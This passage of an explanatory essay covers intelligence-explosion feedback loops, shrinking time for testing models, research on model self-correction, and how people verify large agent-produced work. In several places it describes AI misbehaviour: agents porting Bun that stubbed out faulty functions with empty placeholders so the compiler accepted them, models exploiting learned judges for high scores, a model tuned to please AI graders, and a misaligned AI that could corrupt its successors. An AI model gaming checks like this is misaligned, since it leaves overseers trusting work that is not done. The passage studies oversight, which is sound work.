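The loops with the longest delays are also the most likely to sustain themselves. If robots can build factories and more robots, doubling their number doubles their output, whereas software researchers may run out of easy ideas. Forethought estimates the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the software and chip-technology loops together and about 90% for all three, ignoring regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. A weak software loop would therefore make an explosion slower and later, but not rule it out.

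Ord describes a simple model from 1985 in which Ray Solomonoff supposed that AI took over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AI researchers would then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on, with computer speed becoming infinite after four years. Real chipmakers would need more money and labour for each step, and they cannot refit a factory as fast as the AI researchers can think.

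Governments would also have time to notice a loop that depends on new chip factories, and several points at which to intervene, because the factories take years to build and involve several countries. A software loop could run inside one company on chips it already owns. Eth and Davidson warn that rules based on the amount of computing power would then quickly become outdated, because the models would improve without using more of it.

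### Chan and colleagues against Naam

Two publications released a day apart in September 2026 reached very different conclusions. One was *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) by Alan Chan and colleagues, published by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that copies of a capable AI researcher could add the equivalent of millions more. As those copies built better successors, the workforce would grow again. They find preliminary evidence that this loop could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. They do not treat an explosion as certain, and Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers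 warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they list computing constraints and long training runs among the things that could prevent one.

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) disagrees. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself, let alone run away. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but sees no sign in the data of a sudden explosion. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

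Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explosion. Chan and colleagues mean years of progress compressed into months or less, while Naam asks whether the loop can sustain itself. As the case with r at 0.7 shows, a large AI workforce could compress progress that much even if the loop then weakened, so both could be right for the first year.

They also differ on the strength of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues, whose model Naam links to, measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. Progress sustains itself if each point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, which makes research about twice as productive with each doubling of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that since coding agents arrived, the gain has been about 9% per point, which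 makes research roughly one and a half times as productive with each doubling. On that estimate, the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong for progress to sustain itself. Naam's figure implies a much weaker loop, in which a doubling of efficiency now makes research only about 7% to 15% more productive, if he uses the same threshold.

Both figures are uncertain. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold yearly progress for the whole process of building a model. If that figure is used and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough to meet it. A faster rise in research effort would raise the threshold again. Two of these researchers, in a 2026 research note for the evaluation organisation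 METR, call the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Chan and colleagues disagree with Naam about whether the loop's current strength is a good guide to its strength after full automation. People still do much of the research today, so doubling the efficiency of AI speeds up only part of it. If AI did all of it, the same doubling would double the whole workforce. That would close most or all of the gap that Naam describes, without any new breakthrough in how well AI does research. Naam's conclusion would still hold if experiments, training runs or a few tasks that are hard to automate kept the loop weak even as AI took over the rest.

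Naam's estimate is therefore good evidence against a runaway now, but weaker evidence about a fully automated laboratory. Even full automation would not guarantee an explosion. If r were 1, growth would be exponential but steady, and fixed hardware could bring r below 1. Cunningham and colleagues already see AI's effect on research rising. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites METR's measurement of faster progress inside Anthropic and now expects superintelligence, AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030. A measured speed-up is evidence that the loop is getting stronger, but a loop can greatly speed up research without being able to sustain itself.

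### Less time for each model

Even a modest speed-up can make oversight harder. Suppose testers need six weeks to examine a new model and a company finishes one every twelve weeks. If research goes twice as fast, the next model arrives just as the tests end, which leaves no time to act on the results. At three times the speed, a model arrives every four weeks, and testers can finish only two thirds of their work on each. The company could keep to its twelve-week schedule, but then each model would be a larger step beyond the last one people understood. Ord warns that with larger steps, society would lose its chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

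More testers and better tools could solve part of this problem, and the company could solve the rest by waiting. By the first test for a new kind of problem, a modest speed-up is therefore a difference in degree, though it might be an expensive one. If r were below 1, the speed-up would be hardest to handle at the start. In the case where r is 0.7, the time for each doubling grows from 30 days to 98 within a year, so the testers' work would get easier after the first few months.

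Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that debates about AI safety should focus on a runaway. This is partly right for oversight, since much of the difficulty arises without one. But a runaway would also leave too little time for testing. When r is 2 and the first doubling takes 30 days, software is doubling in less than a day by the fourth month, and adding testers cannot fit six weeks of observation into a day. A minimum training time would leave more time between models, but the improvement from one model to the next could still grow.

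Even then, people would lose control only if they let each round begin before checking the last, and if the systems had goals that people didn't intend or passed on faults that nobody had found. People could instead pause the loop or adopt the speed limits on capability growth that Chan and colleagues propose. Ord raises the possibility that a single misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of its developers, could deliberately corrupt every later system. That could make a loss of control permanent, but it depends on the AI's goals and on what people let it change, neither of which r measures.

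## Experiments on models revising their own answers

An AI system that helps build its successor can pass on any fault it fails to notice, so it matters how well models find their own mistakes. Researchers have mostly studied this on a small scale. They ask a model questions with known answers, tell it to review its answers, and compare its scores before and after. Revision can correct wrong answers, but it can also replace right answers with wrong ones.

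### Early gains and the tests behind them

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write a draft, give feedback on it and rewrite it using the feedback, repeating the last two steps up to four times. Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 points on average. In a dialogue task, GPT-4's revised reply was preferred to its first one in 74.6% of cases.

Mathematics was the exception, with GPT-4's score on school problems going from 92.9% to 93.1% and ChatGPT's barely changing. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its maths answers, although about a quarter of those answers were wrong. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, scores rose by more than five points.

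Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested revision without any outside help. They gave models school maths problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense, then asked them to review and answer again, twice. Every model did worse after revising (scores in %):

| Model | Test | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions |
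|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | Maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Maths | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Common sense | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 | Maths | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 | Common sense | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

When asked to review its maths answers, GPT-3.5 kept them about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. The common-sense questions had plausible wrong options, and being asked to review its answers seems to have led the model to choose them. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

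Some earlier studies had reported large gains because the researchers used the known answers to stop the revision as soon as the model got a question right. This rule prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues applied it, GPT-3.5's common-sense score rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, so the model fixed 57% of its wrong answers. But each question has five options, so guessing randomly among those not yet tried would have fixed half of the wrong answers in two rounds.

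Weak first instructions had also made revision look more effective than it was. In one *Self-Refine* task, a model had to write a sentence using 20 to 30 given words, and revision raised its score from 44 to 67. The instructions for giving feedback explained the task more fully than the instructions for the first draft. When Huang and colleagues gave the model a fuller explanation at the start, its first drafts scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

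Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and argued that in a fair test, the first answer must be the best the model can give with the information it will have when revising. A test is therefore unfair if the model can search the web only during revision, since it could have searched before answering. The model may still run a program it has written, because there is nothing to run until the first draft exists.

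By this standard, they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enabled models to correct themselves on general tasks. Prompting alone did work on some unusually suitable tasks, such as those where the model can check each part of an answer separately. Revision also worked with reliable outside checks or large-scale training. The main obstacle was producing sound feedback, which is consistent with ChatGPT judging its own wrong sums correct.

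### Training a model to revise

Training can improve a model's revisions even when it gets no outside signal while revising. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used a reinforcement learning method called SCoRe. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. An answer checker supplied the scores during training, so the method needs problems with known answers.

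Simpler kinds of training had failed. A model that learned from a fixed set of corrected mistakes got better at fixing those mistakes, but not at fixing the different ones it made after training. Rewarding the final answer didn't work either, because the model could earn the reward by giving its best answer first and then not changing it.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first improves the second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the untrained model would have written, so that there are still mistakes to fix. The second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus for progress between them:

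bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If α is 2, the reward for the second answer is 3 if it corrects a mistake, 1 if it keeps a right answer, 0 if it is still wrong, and −2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

Before training, revision lowered the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, its first answers scored 60.0% and its revised answers 64.4%. Revision improved mainly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. These changes fell from 15.8% to 1.4% of all problems, while changes from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The trained model still corrected only about one in seven of its wrong first answers.

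When Kumar and colleagues trained a model only to give single answers, its first answers scored 61.8%, slightly better than with SCoRe, but revising them lowered the score to 59.4%. So a model can get better at solving problems without getting better at revising its solutions. SCoRe also worked for short programs, with Gemini 1.0 Pro scoring 52.4% on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second, without seeing any test results. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of revision and warn that later rounds may help less.

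### Backtracking within one answer

Reasoning models can revise before they give an answer at all. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how it trained an early version, R1-Zero, without showing it examples of good reasoning. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and simple rules scored them for a correct final answer and the required format. Training then compared each score with the others in its group:

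advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 solutions are right and the format scores are all equal, each right solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes everything in the right solutions more likely, including any step where the model went back and tried another approach. Backtracking therefore doesn't need a separate reward, as long as it leads to right answers often enough.

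During training, R1-Zero's solutions grew longer and the word "wait" suddenly became more common in them. An outside study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), notes that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark where the model reconsiders. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This backtracking was only one of the behaviors that changed, so it can't account for the whole improvement.

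*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested backtracking more directly by planting errors. Each of seven models began a solution and stopped after 100 tokens (roughly 75 words). Another model then inserted a mistake, such as changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division, and the original model continued as if it had written the altered text itself.

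DeepSeek-R1 recovered from most of these errors. Its score fell from 96.4% without planted errors to 89.3% with them on school maths, and from 91.9% to 90.0% on competition maths. It fell further, from 98.4% to 80.0%, on a set of school problems with altered details. The other six models lost an average of 61.6 points on the ordinary school problems. Llama 3.3, which had no special training in long reasoning, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the three smallest models fell to between 9% and 12%.

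QwQ, another reasoning model, scored 66.4% when the error was in its own opening but only 24.0% when a different model had written the opening, so its backtracking may have depended on a familiar style of writing. Silver and colleagues also point out that their planted slips may be easier to notice than a model's natural mistakes. A changed decimal point conflicts with the question, whereas a model makes a natural mistake with the same weights it later uses to check for it.

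Asking a reasoning model to revise a finished answer can still make the answer worse. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Output Critique* with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on five kinds of puzzle and maths problem. With the *Self-Refine* method, R1's average score fell from 69% to 61% and o3-mini's from 73% to 70%. With this method, R1's score fell most in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24. Revision corrected 5% of its answers there and changed 38% from right to wrong.

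Wan and colleagues got better results by having the model write out the quantities, rules and general form of the problem before solving it again. This raised R1's average to 72% and o3-mini's to 78%. A poor result with one revision prompt therefore does not show that a model cannot correct itself.

### Where revision helped in 2026

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked which tasks suit revision. They tested five models on six benchmarks, without tools or hints about the right answers. Three benchmarks had answers that were simply right or wrong:

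- SAT puzzles, in which the model must set a list of variables to true or false so that every one of a set of conditions holds.
- BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, some with multiple-choice answers and some with short written ones.
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, from which they used multiple-choice questions without images.

The other three were the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. For the SAT puzzles and the games, Stav and colleagues used two steps, an answer and then a revision. For the reasoning and exam questions, they added a written critique between the two.

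The first figures in the table below are percentage scores before and after revision. The numbers in brackets, worked out from the published percentages, show how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong.

| Model | SAT puzzles (234) | Reasoning, short answer (about 500) | Reasoning, multiple choice (400) | Humanity's Last Exam (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 (76, 5) | 17.0 → 25.7 (64, 21) | 27.8 → 26.5 (34, 39) | 9.5 → 12.5 (18, 12) |
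| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 (42, 0) | 28.8 → 31.9 (50, 34) | 35.0 → 34.5 (51, 53) | 11.0 → 13.5 (22, 17) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 (34, 1) | 35.3 → 47.0 (70, 12) | 39.0 → 42.8 (28, 13) | 13.5 → 20.0 (30, 17) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 (53, 1) | 38.2 → 43.4 (74, 48) | 42.0 → 47.8 (62, 39) | 16.5 → 23.5 (31, 17) |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 (7, 0) | 80.9 → 82.3 (9, 2) | 84.0 → 85.1 (15, 11) | 34.2 → 35.4 (17, 15) |

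The Gemini Pro row reports results from Gemini 3 Pro Preview for the SAT and reasoning tasks but from Gemini 2.5 Pro for the exam. It covers 375 multiple-choice questions on reasoning and 161 on the exam, fewer than the other rows, because Stav and colleagues left out questions that got no response.

On the SAT puzzles, the five models together corrected 212 wrong answers and changed only seven right answers to wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, they corrected 118 and made 78 right answers wrong, and the gains were statistically significant only for DeepSeek and Gemini Flash Lite. A model can check a SAT solution against each condition in turn, but an expert question often contains nothing that would expose a wrong answer.

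Results in the word games were mixed. Gemini Flash Lite's Wordle score rose from 0.088 to 0.275, on a scale where 1 means guessing the word at once. Mistral never changed a Wordle guess and did not improve. DeepSeek's Hangman score rose from 42.5 to 51.7, while the other models' gains in Hangman were not statistically significant.

In Codenames, one player gives a single-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7% of its clues when asked to review them, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Stav and colleagues suggest that it was replacing clues almost automatically instead of keeping the good ones. But Gemini Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and its score rose from 1.198 to 1.289, so frequent revision can help if the new clues are better than the old ones.

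Two other language models rated the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard by how easily someone could verify an answer. The five models tested tended to gain more from revision on tasks that were easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). The correlation with how much reasoning a task needed was 0.54. Scores rose by 16.2 points on puzzles about working out who owns what from a list of clues, and fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations. When each model was analysed separately, the correlation with ease of checking was significant for three of the five.

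How easily an answer can be checked may partly explain whether revision helps. Checking a solution to the Game of 24 takes only simple arithmetic, yet revision made R1's answers much worse. A model also has to carry out the check and act on the result.

Stav and colleagues kept new facts about the task out of the revision prompts, but the prompts still changed how the models worked. For the short-answer questions, they first told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine", then asked for a critique and more reasoning in later prompts. For the SAT puzzles, they told the model to check every condition in turn only in the revision prompt. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra reasoning that the model could have done the first time, which is close to Huang and colleagues' complaint about *Self-Refine*. A comparison with a longer first attempt would have helped settle this.

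### The limit of repeated revision

If one revision raises a score, a model might seem able to reach 100% by revising often enough. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show why it usually can't. Let p be the share of answers that are right before a revision, K the chance that the model keeps a right answer, and F the chance that it fixes a wrong one. Then

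next accuracy = p × K + (1 − p) × F

The first part counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the wrong ones that the model fixes. Accuracy stops changing when the next accuracy equals p:

p = pK + F − pF

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (1 − K + F) = F, so the ceiling is

ceiling = F / (1 − K + F)

The starting accuracy does not appear in this formula, so a better first answer starts the model closer to the ceiling but doesn't raise the ceiling. Each round multiplies the remaining gap by K − F, so the first few revisions bring most of the gain.

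Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's results show how much the ceiling depends on the task. It kept 141 of its 142 right answers on the SAT puzzles, so K is about 0.993, and fixed 53 of its 92 wrong ones, so F is about 0.576. The ceiling is 0.576 / (0.007 + 0.576), or about 99%. Its score would rise from 61% to 83%, 92% and then 96% over three rounds.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the same model kept only 16 of 33 right answers and fixed 31 of 167 wrong ones. K is about 0.485 and F about 0.186, which gives a ceiling of about 26%. With repeated revision, its score would rise from 16.5% to 23.5%, then to 25.6%, and after that hardly at all. At the ceiling, the model would still fix about 14% of all answers in each round and spoil another 14%, so someone watching the revisions could easily mistake them for progress.

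Stav and colleagues ran only one revision, so these are projections, and they assume that K and F stay constant. Yang and colleagues found that predictions from a single round matched the accuracy of eight models on eight datasets well over five rounds. Most of those models were small, and all were older than the ones Stav and colleagues tested. Yang and colleagues also caution that real self-correction can be much more complex than their theory.

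The assumption that the chances stay constant is most doubtful when some errors are much harder to fix than others. Suppose a model never changes a right answer to a wrong one, fixes half of its mistakes in the first round, and can never fix the other half. The first round gives an F of 0.5, so the formula predicts an eventual score of 100%, but the score stops rising after that round because the model can't fix the remaining mistakes.

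If an outside check, such as a program test or a proof checker, reliably stops the model from replacing right answers with wrong ones, K becomes 1 and the ceiling rises to 100% for any F above zero, even if the check doesn't make the model better at finding solutions. But the same caution applies, since repeated rejections won't enable a model to fix a mistake that is beyond its abilities.

### Whether models know when they are wrong

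A model that revises without outside help needs some way to tell which of its answers are doubtful. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, tests this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which models may decline to answer. Overall scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test came out in November 2025, the best score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra at 44. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so older and newer figures aren't strictly comparable.

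Artificial Analysis also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. This "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. The late-October figures in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

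These differences would matter a great deal to someone relying on the answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 40, a model with a rate of 59% answers about 24 wrongly and declines to answer 16, while a model with a rate of 4% answers one or two wrongly and declines the other 38 or so. But a model can have a low rate without knowing much. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis's autumn listing, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

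Recent models can also be unreliable on questions they usually get right. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often a model answers easy questions correctly every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4%. These occasional slips should be among the easiest to correct, because another attempt will probably be right, but the model still has to recognise which answer was wrong.

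Neither test includes a revision step, so they can't show how many of these errors a late-2026 model would catch if it reviewed its answers. But they show that strong models still present wrong answers as if they knew them to be correct. A model that tends to guess rather than decline to answer has the same weakness ChatGPT had when it approved its own incorrect sums.

### Why repairing answers is different from correcting goals

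These results suggest that the owner of the online shop can trust the agent's own review more when it checks a delivery charge against the price list than when it relies on remembering a customs rule. The agent can check the charge much as a model can check a SAT puzzle, but it is less able to notice that it has misremembered the rule, because nothing in its program would conflict with the mistake. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini Flash Lite still had 153 of 200 answers wrong after reviewing all of them, so the owner could learn little from the agent's review of answers of that kind.

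None of the experiments tests whether a model corrects its goals. The researchers decide beforehand what counts as a right answer, and K and F measure how well revision moves the model towards it. Both could be high in a system with the wrong goal, such as the self-correcting bottle factory that rents a second warehouse instead of cutting production.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, come closest to testing values. They repeatedly told a small model to make its text less toxic, and over several rounds toxicity fell and then levelled off. In another run, they gave the model immoral instructions in the second, fifth and eighth rounds. A measure of toxicity in the model's internal activity rose at once, even after rounds with only moral instructions. The model revised towards whatever goal the instructions set, so its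 improvement in the first run is not evidence that it had adopted a better goal of its own.

Training has a similar limitation. DeepSeek scored R1-Zero's maths answers with fixed rules because it had found that models learn to exploit a judge that is itself a trained model, earning high scores without doing what the judge was meant to reward. A model trained with such a judge could become very good at revising its answers to raise its score, even when the revisions don't make the answers better.

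The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that a current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one user's judgement and not a controlled test, but it illustrates how a model can be good at solving problems without pursuing the right aim.

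To test whether a system corrects its goals, researchers would need cases in which its aim differs from what people want. They would then have to tell the system about the difference and check whether it changes its aim and whether the change lasts without reminders. A high score on revised answers to maths problems does not predict whether a system would pass this test.

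## How fast AI systems solve problems, and how long people take to check them

Much of the most impressive AI work of 2026 relied on outside checks, because a model that only rereads its own answers misses too many of its mistakes. Outside checks can also replace part of a human reviewer's work, which matters more as agents produce more work than anyone could read.

### Attempt, check and repair

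*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust in May 2026. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. After the agents had drafted every file, the compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, listed about 16,000 errors. One agent fixed the errors in a section of the code, two others looked for reasons the fixes were wrong, and a fourth made the corrections they suggested. The two reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them. Once the whole program compiled, the agents ran its tests and handled each failure the same way. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

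In mathematics, agents often check their work with Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can verify every step. An agent writes a proof of one small theorem. If the proof fails, Lean shows where, and the agent changes that part and tries again. Once Lean accepts the proof, other agents can build on the theorem without rereading the proof.

The speed of checking matters because most attempts fail. If an agent has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it needs about 45 tries for a 90% chance of at least one success. Checking them all adds 45 minutes to the work if each check takes a minute, but nine working weeks if a person needs a day to read each try. Many agents can also work in parallel, because each piece of work gets its own check.

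The result is only as good as the check. When Sumner asked for every part of Bun to compile, the agents replaced some faulty functions with empty placeholders, which the compiler accepted. Sumner noticed this and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours.

### Three results and how long they took

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize for each of seven problems, including whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, in which a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, reaches unlimited speed in a finite time.

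On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems. Some groups tried to prove a statement and others tried to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents solved a problem related to Navier–Stokes, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. The agents could run code as they searched, but the full formal check came at the end.

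Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that computing for all the problems together would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, although OpenAI used a different, unreleased model.

Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, but nobody had put a complete version into a form that a computer could check, and mathematicians expected that to take years. Dozens of agents run by the AI company Anthropic did it in 11 days, starting on 7 August, according to the company's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. They wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents which parts to do first. Early attempts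 had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. They succeeded after Peng's team gave them a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

The translation of Bun's 535,496 lines of code also took 11 days, with one engineer directing up to 64 agents at a time. Sumner spent about three hours working out rules for the translation with the model, tried them on three files before starting on the other 1,445, and spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and changing their instructions. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner, who works for the model's maker, Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

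### Speed and numbers

These results came quickly in calendar time, but that doesn't mean each agent worked quickly. Multiplying the number of agents by the hours they ran gives a rough upper limit on the work they put in:

| Task | Agents | Hours | Agent-hours | Working years of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids without viscosity | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Navier–Stokes | 10,000 | 88 | 880,000 | 440 |
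| Bun | 64 | 264 | 16,896 | 8.4 |

The Navier–Stokes figure is probably too high, because many of the agents joined partway through. Even so, 10,000 people working eight hours a day would put in 880,000 hours in 11 days. No employer could find 10,000 suitable mathematicians, or easily coordinate them, but the comparison shows that much of the speed could come simply from the number of agents.

Sumner's estimate for Bun, three engineers for a year, comes to about 6,000 hours, so the agents may have worked nearly three times as many hours as the engineers would have needed. They finished sooner because dozens of them worked at once, day and night. Each could also write quickly, at about 20 lines a minute at their peak, or about 1,300 for the whole group. But they spent much of the 11 days fixing errors, running tests and waiting for an overloaded disk.

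An overseer has to deal with the combined output of all the agents. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent one another 2.7 million messages in less than four days. Someone who spent a minute reading each message would need 45,000 hours, or more than 22 working years.

### Reading a million lines of code

Suppose a careful reader gets through 400 lines of code an hour, though the actual rate would vary with the reader and the code. One person would then need about 167 eight-hour days to read as many lines as the old version of Bun had, and about 315 days to read the 1,009,272 lines that the translation added. At twice that speed, reading the added lines would still take about 158 days, while the translation itself took 11.

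More readers could close this gap. Twenty-nine people could read the new code in 11 working days, with about 40% of the effort that Sumner thinks it would have taken to write it by hand. For Bun, the obstacle is therefore cost, but few companies that use agents to save money would pay people to read everything the agents write.

Sumner read much of the new code alongside the original, but relied mainly on tests. Bun's tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux they made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner did not skip or delete any of them, and merged the new version only when it passed on all six kinds of computer that Bun supports.

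These tests covered only what Bun's developers had thought to test, and they missed at least 19 faults that the translation introduced. The team has since fixed all of them. One fault came from a necessary line of code that sat inside a check. Zig runs that kind of check in every version of a program, but Rust leaves it out of the version users get, so the code worked for the developers and failed for users. The agents had also left in a temporary number that cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

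Reading every line might not have caught these faults either, because most of them came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. After the merge, the team added continuous tests with random input, which had run Bun's parsers 100 billion times by July and led to about 15 proposed fixes. By then Willison (2026) had confirmed that Anthropic's own coding tool was running on the Rust version, apparently on millions of devices. The team had replaced most of the reading with testing, both before and after release. That is reasonable when developers can fix faults in an update, but less so when a single fault does permanent harm.

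### What a time horizon measures

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it first estimates how long a human expert takes over each task, then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. If t is the task's length in human hours and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the curve has the form

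chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the early 2026 model Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Those figures make b about 0.53, so the model would succeed at about two thirds of four-hour tasks and a quarter of 100-hour tasks.

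Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from METR's November update that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks AI systems can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold a year. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, or just over threefold a year (METR, 2026).

The exact figures are uncertain, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. As of January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that errors in the human times might be inflating the best models' 50% horizons, and one approach suggested they should be about 30% shorter. In *I underestimated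 AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

A 40-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 40 hours, though people often misread it as meaning that an agent can work on its own for that long. An agent might finish such a task in 20 minutes or a week, and its horizon would be the same. An overseer can use the horizon to estimate how large a task an agent can complete, but not how soon it will finish or whether a particular attempt succeeded.

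If an agent succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person 40 hours, someone has to check two attempts, on average, to get one success. The agent saves 32 hours of human work if each check takes four hours, but none if each takes 20. An agent saves human time only if checking each attempt takes less time than the task's length multiplied by the success rate. A program that checks the work using almost no human time can therefore make even an unreliable agent useful.

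### What a proof checker leaves for people

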